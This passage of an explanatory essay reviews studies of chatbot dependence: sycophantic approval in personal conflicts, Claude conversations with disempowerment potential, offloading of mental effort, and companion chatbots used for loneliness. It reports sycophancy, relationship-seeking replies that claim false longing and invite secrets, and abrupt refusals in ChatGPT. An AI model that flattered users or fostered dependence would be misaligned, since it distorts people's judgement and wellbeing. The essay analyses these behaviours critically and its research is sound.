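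The third experiment used conflicts from participants' own lives. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,713 people and kept those who could recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or crossing a boundary in a relationship. After an attention check, 800 remained. Each discussed their conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the model to treat the actions of half the participants as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and those of the rest as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

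The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing replies, compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Intention to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
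| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combined three items: apologising, doing something to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person, which may partly explain the difference. Participants nonetheless rated the agreeing replies as higher in quality, by about 9% in the live chats, where they also trusted the model 8 to 9% more.

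A warm tone did not change how much the replies influenced participants' judgement. Participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" would offer little protection. The advice had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. A one-point gap in the live chats could therefore mean that agreement raised people's confidence by a point, that condemnation lowered it by a point, or some of each. An ordinary friend would probably agree or condemn less bluntly. Nobody established who had been in the wrong in the live chats, so greater confidence was not always a mistake.

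The title's "promotes dependence" also goes beyond what was measured. After a single reply or conversation, participants rated their trust and how likely they were to return, but nobody recorded whether they came back or found it hard to stay away. Their answers suggest that they wanted to return, which helps explain how a version of GPT-4o that flattered people could do well in user tests, as happened in April 2025.

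### Whether an unsure user gets more agreement

If a chatbot exploited doubt in particular, it should agree more readily with someone who sounds unsure. The closest evidence from Cheng and colleagues is a separate test of 11 language models on 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum. The posters were unsure whether they had behaved badly, and the forum had decided that they had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Expressing doubt therefore does not protect a user from unearned approval. But the test included no matching posts from people who were certain they were right, so it cannot show whether doubt makes approval more or less likely.

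"Agreement" is also ambiguous when a user doubts themselves. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user's claim but approves of the user. A test that counted only agreement with stated claims would record this as disagreement, although it may be what the user hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues call such approval of a user's actions, views or self-image social sycophancy.

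A direct test would describe the same conflict in three versions, with a narrator who is sure of being right, undecided, or fairly sure of being wrong. It would count separately how often models agree with the narrator about the facts and how often they reassure the narrator about their character. Models might well agree more often with the confident narrator and reassure the doubtful one more often, and averaging the two counts would hide both effects.

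### Reliance and deference in conversations with Claude

Experiments can show what agreement does, but not how often people hand their judgement to a chatbot in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

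One Claude model filtered out conversations that had almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". Four of the scales concern reliance and deference.

| What the model graded | A mild case | A severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and dependency | Checks with the AI habitually, or feels uneasy without it | Cannot function without it | 1 in 2,500 |
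| Authority projection | Treats the AI as the expert in some areas | Submits to it as a supreme or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |
| Delegated value judgements | Occasionally asks for its opinion on values | Systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | Asks for direction on small decisions | Hands over many decisions across several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies come from Anthropic's own summary of the research. Milder reliance was much more common, at about 1 conversation in 150. Even at the lower rate, severe reliance would occur in 40,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

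The descriptions of severe reliance resemble a more extreme version of Hailey's case. Users consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about message limits, and kept returning after saying they would act on their own. People who left moral judgements to Claude repeatedly asked "am I wrong" about one situation, but their questions usually did not grow more extreme. When Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it most often did so through sycophantic approval. These conversations did tend to escalate, as users based larger claims on each confirmation.

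Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that trained on these ratings would learn of some harm only after it had happened, and would probably miss cases in which users never found out.

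To test whether training would reinforce the behaviour, the researchers used a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite deference, they used the model to score up to 32 candidate replies and selected the highest-scoring one. This did not much change the rate of disempowering replies, which suggests that Anthropic's training signal neither encourages Claude to take over people's decisions nor reliably discourages it from doing so.

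These rates call for some caution. The grading model came within one severity level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could miss the cycle of reassurance-seeking that clinicians describe. Someone who opens a new chat every evening to ask about the same mole would appear as a series of unremarkable conversations. Deference is also not always harmful, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these verdicts and scripts, and that Claude complied rather than steering them. This is evidence against deliberate manipulation, but Claude could still have learned a habit of going along with such requests in training.

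### The slot-machine comparison

A rival explanation is that people return because they cannot predict what they will get. In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), Shen and Yoon reviewed research on addiction and inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.ai and Replika. As Iyer summarises their argument in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), some chatbot answers are more satisfying than others, and this reward uncertainty tends to increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. Five of the eight chatbots display their answers word by word and two fade them in, which Shen and Yoon compare to the graphics on a slot machine.

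Reward uncertainty can be measured as variance. If a machine pays out one coin with probability p and nothing otherwise, the variance of the reward is p × (1 − p). This is zero when the machine always pays or never pays, and highest, at 0.25, when it pays half the time. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the coin would be a satisfying answer. If the man with the mole asks twice and gets the same advice in different words, his reward has hardly varied.

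Shen and Yoon apply findings about gambling and other rewards to chatbots by analogy. Neither they nor the other studies described in this section measured reward uncertainty in chatbot users, and examining an interface cannot show how anyone's brain or behaviour responds to it. The word-by-word display also has a simpler explanation. A language model produces text piece by piece, and showing each piece as it is produced lets people start reading sooner.

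The slot-machine account also conflicts with the clinical account of the reassurance loop, in which people return because the chatbot relieves their doubt so dependably. Making a chatbot's answers more consistent should lead anxious users to repeat questions more often if the clinical account is right, and less often if the slot-machine account is right. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people return unprompted to two chatbots of equal average quality, one steadily good and the other alternating between excellent and poor. The Chai experiments are weak evidence for dependability, since avoiding unwelcome replies improved retention more than prolonging chats did.

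Both accounts could be partly right. A person who keeps regenerating an answer until it feels certain is acting somewhat like a gambler at a slot machine. But that person stops once they get that answer, at least until the next doubt, whereas a gambler often keeps playing after a win.

### Doubts about the companion itself

A companion chatbot can be the source of a user's doubts as well as the place to take them. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic and many with ChatGPT. They found three kinds of uncertainty: what the companion was and whether it could feel anything; whether the company behind it would change it or was using it to sell subscriptions; and whether such a relationship was acceptable or had any future.

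Many users put their questions to the chatbot. One woman asked ChatGPT why it insisted that it had chosen her if it had to follow its code. Such a question can easily lead to another, because the answer comes from the chatbot whose sincerity the user doubts. Questions about practical faults were easier to settle. Another user asked her companion chatbot why it had said something odd, traced the problem to her own settings, and changed them.

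Unpredictability mostly bothered these users. A man whose Character.ai friend forgot an injury they had agreed on said it pulled him out of the moment. Another user said that ChatGPT's sudden refusals made it feel unsafe to open up. Some people avoided topics that caused trouble, some lowered their expectations, and some withdrew. This counts against the idea that people get hooked because replies are erratic, but the study only included people who had become attached to a chatbot, so it would have missed anyone the glitches drove away early. According to research on human couples that Zhang and Xie draw on, people sometimes preserve a doubt because it leaves room for hope. A user who would rather not know whether a chatbot's affection is real may likewise have a reason to keep talking without asking.

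### The case that a good answer ends the conversation

Users don't always fall into this loop. Most people who ask a question want to know the answer, and many stop once they have it. The best argument for chatbots here depends on calibration, which means that a chatbot's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the claims a calibrated chatbot makes with 80% confidence are true.

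A calibrated reply to the man with the mole would tell him which changes matter, how worrying his description sounds, and that only an examination can settle the question. This would give him something to do other than ask again, and show him why asking again wouldn't help. If his description suggests a 3% chance of cancer (an invented figure), a second reply based on the same description should still put the chance at 3%, while a dermatologist's examination could raise or lower it substantially. Anthropic used a similar standard in grading Claude. When a user feared a rare disease because of common symptoms, Anthropic counted a reply as free of distortion if it noted how many conditions share those symptoms and advised seeing a doctor.

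Zaboski and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that a model that hedges gives users less certainty and so should interfere less with treatment. Hailey's history also supports the argument slightly, because she used ChatGPT to break up long texts too, at first mainly to save time.

However, calibrated answers may work worst for the people most at risk. An honest answer leaves some doubt, and a person with OCD may find even a 3% chance unbearable. Studies that Zaboski and colleagues cite found that people with OCD ask more insistently when an answer does not feel certain enough. A careful reply could therefore prompt more questions at first, even if it weakens the habit over several months by giving less relief. Balanced answers about personal conflicts carry a different risk, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often heard neutral replies as approval.

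For such users, the fifth repetition of a question may need a different kind of answer from the first. A therapist would point out the pattern and decline to reassure again, but a chatbot does not reliably detect that its reassurance has become part of the disorder. Zaboski and colleagues propose measuring, for each reassurance episode, how quickly the reply came, how much hedging it contained, how closely it matched the fear, and how many times the person returned to the same worry. A trial could randomly assign anxious users to calibrated or confidently soothing replies and track those returns for several weeks. This could show whether admitting uncertainty stops users from seeking reassurance repeatedly or only makes the cycle more uncomfortable.

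## Mental effort: ready answers and the habit of asking

The student stuck on her essay has a different problem from the man with the mole. She could write the next paragraph herself, but it would take an hour of unpleasant concentration, and ChatGPT can write one in seconds.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. People did it long before chatbots, with shopping lists, calculators and reminders. According to research reviewed in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people weigh the expected benefit of offloading against the effort of using the aid, and they offload more when they doubt their own ability. This comparison favors offloading for a learner, because handing over the work saves effort immediately, while the benefit of practice comes weeks later and she may not notice it.

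### A simple rule for when to ask

The decision can be written as a rule. A person consults the chatbot when

p(chatbot) × V − E(chatbot) > p(self) × V − E(self)

V is what a good result is worth to her, p is the chance of getting one by each route, and E is the effort each route takes, measured in the same units as V. Using a chatbot takes some effort too, because she has to explain the task and check the reply.

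Suppose a good paragraph is worth 10 points to the student. ChatGPT has a 70% chance of producing one, because it hasn't tracked her argument closely. The effort of explaining and checking takes away 2.5 points, so asking ChatGPT is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2.5 = 4.5 points. The table shows what writing the paragraph herself is worth on three evenings. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Evening | Her chance of a good paragraph | Her effort | Value of writing it herself | Value of asking | Her choice |
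|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, in practice | 80% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Writes |
| Tired, in practice | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Asks |
| Rested, out of practice | 75% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | Asks |

At first, a user asks a chatbot to write for her only because she is tired. If she asks often enough to get out of practice, writing on her own becomes harder and less likely to succeed, so she starts asking even when she is rested. Each request makes the next one slightly more likely, even though the chatbot has not improved or encouraged her to return.

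The loop can also lead her to ask less often. If she studies ChatGPT's paragraph and learns how to link two pieces of evidence, her own chance of success might rise to 85% and her effort fall to 2.8, which would raise the value of writing on her own to 5.7. The rule also depends on what she believes about her ability, so losing confidence could lead her to ask more often, even if she writes as well as ever.

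Maier and colleagues provide some evidence that people who ask for a complete answer tend to ask for another. They had 704 adults in Britain practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. Among participants who received no feedback on how they were using the assistant, those who had just asked for a complete answer asked for another on the next problem about 70% of the time. Overall, this group asked for complete answers on fewer than one problem in five. The gap between these rates fits a self-reinforcing habit, but much of it probably reflects lasting differences between people, since about 60% of them never asked for a complete answer. Feedback lowered the repetition rate to 56%, which suggests that the tendency is not entirely fixed.

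### Giving up sooner without the chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. They tested whether briefly receiving ready answers changes what people do once the answers stop.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had an assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer immediately. They then removed the assistant without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone. The control group had no help on any of the problems. Anyone could press a button to skip a problem. Because pay did not depend on correct answers and mistakes carried no penalty, Liu and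 colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

The second experiment repeated this with changes to the design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The table gives the results on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
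|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do fractions. But such people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so those left in the control group may have been more able than those left in the AI group.

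The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which was later removed, as the assistant was. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up more easily comes mainly from the smaller reading experiment.

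Lower scores also do not necessarily mean that anyone lost a skill. The control group practised throughout the session and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Participants who copied answers missed most of that practice, so they may simply have learned less. Missed practice does not explain the extra skipping as well, but some people may have been annoyed to lose a tool that had been doing the work for them, and there was no penalty for skipping.

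How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group, which solved 77%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so differences in ability or motivation could explain some of the gap between those who wanted answers and those who wanted hints. People who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%. Like the control group, they had had no help, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

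Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. First, a tool that finishes tasks in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. In the student's case, this would raise E(self) without any change in her writing. Second, people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do, and so misjudge p(self). Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments measured neither.

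The fractions study by Maier and colleagues gives a reason to think the assistant's default behaviour matters. Its assistant offered guidance on how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if the participant explicitly asked. Afterwards, people who had used it without feedback or rewards solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial harm or a modest benefit. Fewer than 40% of participants with this assistant ever asked for a complete answer, possibly because asking took a small extra step. Nobody has randomly assigned people to the two assistants, so differences between the participants or the problems could also explain the contrast.

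### Following a chatbot that is wrong

The assistants in these experiments gave correct answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do when some answers are wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred."

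In their three main experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle, ask it anything and then type whatever answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the others. It added a short explanation in both cases.

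In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. Those who had it opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Confidence did not clearly fall among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

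The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they did not use the chatbot more often or follow its wrong answers more readily than people without a time limit. This is a little surprising if people surrender to save effort, since a deadline makes careful thought harder. But typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would check the chatbot's answers if they had a reason to. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

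| When people consulted the chatbot | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct answer | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 20% | 42% |

Participants with financial incentives and feedback became more selective about which of the chatbot's answers they accepted, rather than more suspicious of all of them. But they still accepted most of its wrong answers. They solved 46% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle that everyone had to do without it. Because the same people received both incentives and feedback, the experiment cannot show which one helped.

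The 80% figure may include people who reached the wrong answer on their own. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of themselves, and participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and opened the chat to check would count as having followed the chatbot. Shaw and Nave classified 73% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender, but they inferred this from the final answer, which doesn't show how hard anyone had thought. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage because it compares people who had a misleading chatbot available with people who had none, without relying on guesses about what they were thinking.

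People with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. Those who did better on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thought, were less affected. Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

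### From one session to a habit

Neither set of experiments measured dependence over weeks. Liu and colleagues tested people on three problems immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, and do not know whether the effect lasted until the next day or would grow with daily use. Their participants could not choose to use the assistant again, so the experiments cannot show whether ready answers lead people to ask more often. Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to use the assistant, but only within one sitting, and did not test how well they could think without it afterwards. People who copied a wrong answer may still have been able to think for themselves later.

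A test of dependence would have to last for weeks, then take the chatbot away to see how well people managed and how hard they found it to stop. An experiment in which people gave up chatbots for two weeks comes closer. Maier and colleagues also cite an observational study in which experienced doctors, after months of working with AI, found fewer growths during colonoscopies done without it. That is a worrying result about a professional skill, but the AI was not a chatbot, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to use it.

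Users' own accounts cover a longer period but are less rigorous. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written answers from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. Participants associated dependence with turning to a chatbot constantly and for every kind of question, using it to save time, and relying on it to learn, make decisions or handle emotions for them.

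Several of the accounts resemble the student's loop. One programmer noticed their coding skills weakening as they reviewed more code and wrote less of it. They also felt that hours of unaided work on a problem now brought little benefit, which is close to the comparison in the choice rule. Another participant used a chatbot for schoolwork to "just get it over with," knowing that the information would not help later. Someone else wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot," but accepted that they could learn new things alone. Like Hailey, that person describes losing confidence more than ability.

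The people who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups. This makes sense if the chatbot mainly saves them effort, because a ready answer takes a minute to get. A company that looked only for very long conversations would miss someone who asks forty short questions a day. Only five of the 74 mentioned companionship, so most of this reliance had little to do with wanting a friend. Even so, when participants considered 15 chatbot features that might affect how much they used them, only validation of their thoughts and feelings clearly separated the two groups.

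Most of the users who called themselves dependent nonetheless disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires, which borrow heavily from research on addiction, miss what dependence is like for these users. Some participants may have used "dependent" to mean only that they used a chatbot a lot. The study asked people about dependence but did not test their skills, so it shows that some young adults believe their abilities are fading, but not whether they are right.

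### Effort put into a companion

Users can also become attached to a companion chatbot through the effort they put into it, as well as the effort it saves them. A user may spend hours choosing its name and face, correcting its manner and telling it about her family. This is the investment step of Eyal's Hook Model.

The effort of setting up a companion might keep the woman who chats at one in the morning from leaving it, for two reasons. The first is practical. Suppose, using invented figures, that she has spent ten hours on the setup and that a rival would give her extra enjoyment worth one hour of her time each month. If she had to repeat the setup, the extra enjoyment would take ten months to make up for those ten hours, so she could sensibly stay even if she felt no attachment. The second reason is psychological. People value things more when they have helped to make them, which researchers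 call the IKEA effect.

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested the second idea on a small scale, with 162 American adults who chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. A third saw no picture of the chatbot, a third picked one of seven ready-made animal avatars, and a third described an avatar for an image model to draw, such as a wise old owl wearing reading glasses. Participants rated their rapport with the chatbot on a five-point scale.

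Participants who created an avatar reported more rapport than those who picked a ready-made one (3.96 versus 3.53). Neither group differed reliably from people who saw no avatar, so the result does not establish that creating an avatar increases rapport; picking one may have reduced it. People with ready-made avatars were more likely to talk about the AI system itself, and those conversations tended to have the lowest rapport. Brandt and Wang suggest that creating something turned participants from evaluators into co-creators, but they did not test this explanation. Rapport was the only one of seven outcomes on which the avatar made a statistically significant difference.

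The paradox in the title comes from another part of the experiment. For half the participants, the chatbot continually adjusted its style to match theirs. They rated it as less personal, less satisfying and even less adaptive than the other participants rated a chatbot with a constant style. Brandt and Wang think the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent.

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations has also had less effect than the investment theory would suggest. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, answers from a survey completed beforehand for another, and no personal information for the rest. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but the group whose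 chatbot had the summaries felt no closer than the other two.

The main test of over-reliance had a similar result. Participants had to suggest new uses for a household object, and the AI offered some impossible ideas. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more of these than people whose chatbot had started afresh each day. Those with the chatbot that remembered them accepted somewhat more of its plausible ideas, and the amount they disclosed in conversation grew faster, but both findings are less certain because they come from exploratory analyses.

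Five days is a short time to build a shared history, and users did no deliberate work to create this memory. Participants were also paid to come back. No participant in either experiment had to choose between staying and leaving, the choice that matters for dependence. A better test would let long-standing users transfer their companion's memory and settings to a rival product. If many then left, the trouble of starting again had been keeping them. If they stayed with a product they rated as worse, attachment would be a likelier explanation.

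### When saving effort is sensible

Offloading is often a good decision. It can free attention for other work and, according to research cited by Maier and colleagues, even improve memory for new material. But it matters which part of the task a person hands over. The student loses little of what the essay was meant to teach her if she asks ChatGPT to format her references, but she may lose most of it if she asks ChatGPT to construct her argument. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study based on logic puzzles, likewise treats reliance as not necessarily harmful and examines whether people keep working on problems themselves while help is available.

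Even the experiments on cognitive surrender support this defence to some extent. If the chatbot is right on a share q of the puzzles, the first experiment implies an average score of

71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q)

A chatbot that was right half the time (q = 0.5) raised average accuracy from the 46% that people achieved alone to about 51%, because its right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. People would break even with a chatbot that was right about 36% of the time, and one that was right 95% of the time would raise the average to 69%. These estimates assume that people would consult and follow the chatbot as often as they did in the experiment. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

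The calculation covers only the answers people gave while they had help. It leaves out what they might have learned by working alone, and it counts every mistake equally, although a wrong answer about a drug dose could do far more harm than one about a bat and a ball. It also doesn't account for who is learning. A qualified accountant who hands over routine arithmetic is in a different position from a child who has not yet learned fractions.

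Whether a chatbot exploits a user's dislike of effort or just saves them work depends partly on what the user wanted. A ready-made letter serves someone who only needs the letter, even if they come back for another next week. But if a student has said she wants to become a better writer, a chatbot that keeps supplying whole paragraphs is working against her goal. That could still be an accident of training, since complete answers are likely to please raters. It would be exploitation by design if a company knew its users were losing skills they wanted to keep, had a workable alternative, such as a design that makes users think first, and rejected it because dependent users return more often. None of these studies contains evidence of such a decision.

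A user can accept a loss of skill in exchange for time, as many drivers do with navigation apps, but only if they know about the loss. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice but worse in the later exam, and did not realise that their performance had suffered. A trial could therefore regularly give one group their results from short tests taken without the chatbot, and give another group no results. If the informed users kept asking for complete answers, they would probably be accepting the loss. If they cut back sharply, their earlier use had depended on not knowing about it.

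## Loneliness: warmth, disclosure and claims of friendship

At one in the morning, a woman types to a chatbot, "I got the promotion today and there was nobody to tell." She isn't asking a question or giving it a task.

She has signalled that she is alone without using the word "lonely". The chatbot may reply warmly and ask a question that invites her to disclose more. It may also present itself as someone who cares about her and is always available. If the replies fit what she wrote, she may feel heard, which psychologists define as sensing that someone has understood her and listened with attention, empathy and respect. Once she has told the chatbot something private, its next reply can be more personal, and the cycle can repeat.

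A warm reply can encourage the user to confide more in the chatbot or to share the news with someone else, though. One reply might be, "I'm so proud of you! I was hoping you'd come and talk to me tonight. I'm always here, whatever the hour, and you never have to pretend with me. What else have you been keeping to yourself?" Another might be, "Congratulations! It's a shame to get news like that when everyone's asleep. What will the new job involve? You said your sister helped with the application, so she might love a text about it in the morning."

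Both replies comfort her and ask a question. The first is relationship-seeking, meaning it tries to build a bond. It claims a longing that the program did not have, hints that she has to pretend with other people, and asks for more secrets. The second stays on her news and reminds her that her sister would want to hear it. This works only because she has a sister who would. Someone estranged from their family could feel dismissed by the same suggestion.

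A developer who rewarded long conversations might well end up with a chatbot that gives the first reply. Some researchers also treat a user's wish to keep talking as a sign of quality. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) includes it among 11 measures of how well a chatbot provides emotional companionship.

Some companies openly design for lonely users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) quotes an App Store listing that describes Replika as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you." Replika's chief executive and investors told the researchers that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped. These statements are good evidence that the company meant to attract lonely people, but they don't show that anyone wanted them to stay lonely.

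### Relief after one conversation

De Freitas and colleagues first examined 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot that assembles replies from messages typed by previous users. Users explicitly expressed loneliness in about 5% of them. These conversations averaged 99 turns and 34 minutes, compared with 48 turns and 18 minutes for the rest. Lonely people may have wanted to talk for longer, but loneliness is also more likely to come up in a longer conversation.

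The team then ran an experiment in which adults recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with the same AI, presented as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
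| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. The reduction was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the drop among YouTube viewers could have been due to chance. The groups were also small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had misunderstood a question about the survey, and the results held when the researchers included them. The largest drop is the least reliable because that group includes only the 37% who believed they were talking to a human.

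Another experiment, with 1,381 people, examined why the chats helped. Everyone talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4, but the chatbots had different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 points among those who talked to an assistant told to be formal and unemotional. It did not fall among those who talked to a bot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. On average, people rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the restricted bot.

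The companion also scored higher for performance, which included keeping track of the conversation. Feeling heard statistically accounted for more of the relief than performance did. But participants rated all of this after the chat, so people who already felt better may have judged the chatbot more kindly.

Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so the researchers ran a version with 713 people in which they asked only at the end. Those who had talked to the companion scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the restricted bot, so the earlier results don't seem to depend on asking twice.

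### Why relief that fades can still bring people back

In the week-long study, people talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion chatbot that remembered details from earlier conversations. A comparison group only reported their loneliness each day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days with the chatbot, loneliness fell during each day's session, by 5.9 points on average. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same on each later day.

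Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because people found the daily questions supportive. The chatbot therefore gave relief each day, but it did not clearly make people less lonely from one day to the next. De Freitas (2026) agrees in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describing the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief."

Even brief relief can encourage a habit. The woman feels better within minutes of opening the app, so negative reinforcement can bring her back, as it does the man with the mole. Lasting relief might reduce her use because she would be lonely less often, but if the loneliness returns the next night, she has a reason to open the app again.

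The chatbot also has an advantage over her friends because it relieves her loneliness quickly. Suppose a text to a friend would lower her loneliness by 12 points if the friend answered that night, but the chance of an answer is one in three (both figures are invented). On average, the text would lower her loneliness by 4 points that night, while the chatbot reliably lowers it by about 6. She could sensibly choose the chatbot every night and still be lonelier in six months than if she had kept texting her friends, even though the chatbot never discouraged her from texting them.

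Participants in the week-long study earned a $15 bonus for completing all seven days, so the study doesn't show that relief brought them back. People who sent more messages felt slightly more relief, about one extra point for every dozen additional messages. That link was weak, and people may have written more because they were enjoying the conversation. One participant had been unsure about talking to an AI every day but came to call it "a rather pleasant routine."

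### A chatbot compared with a stranger over two weeks

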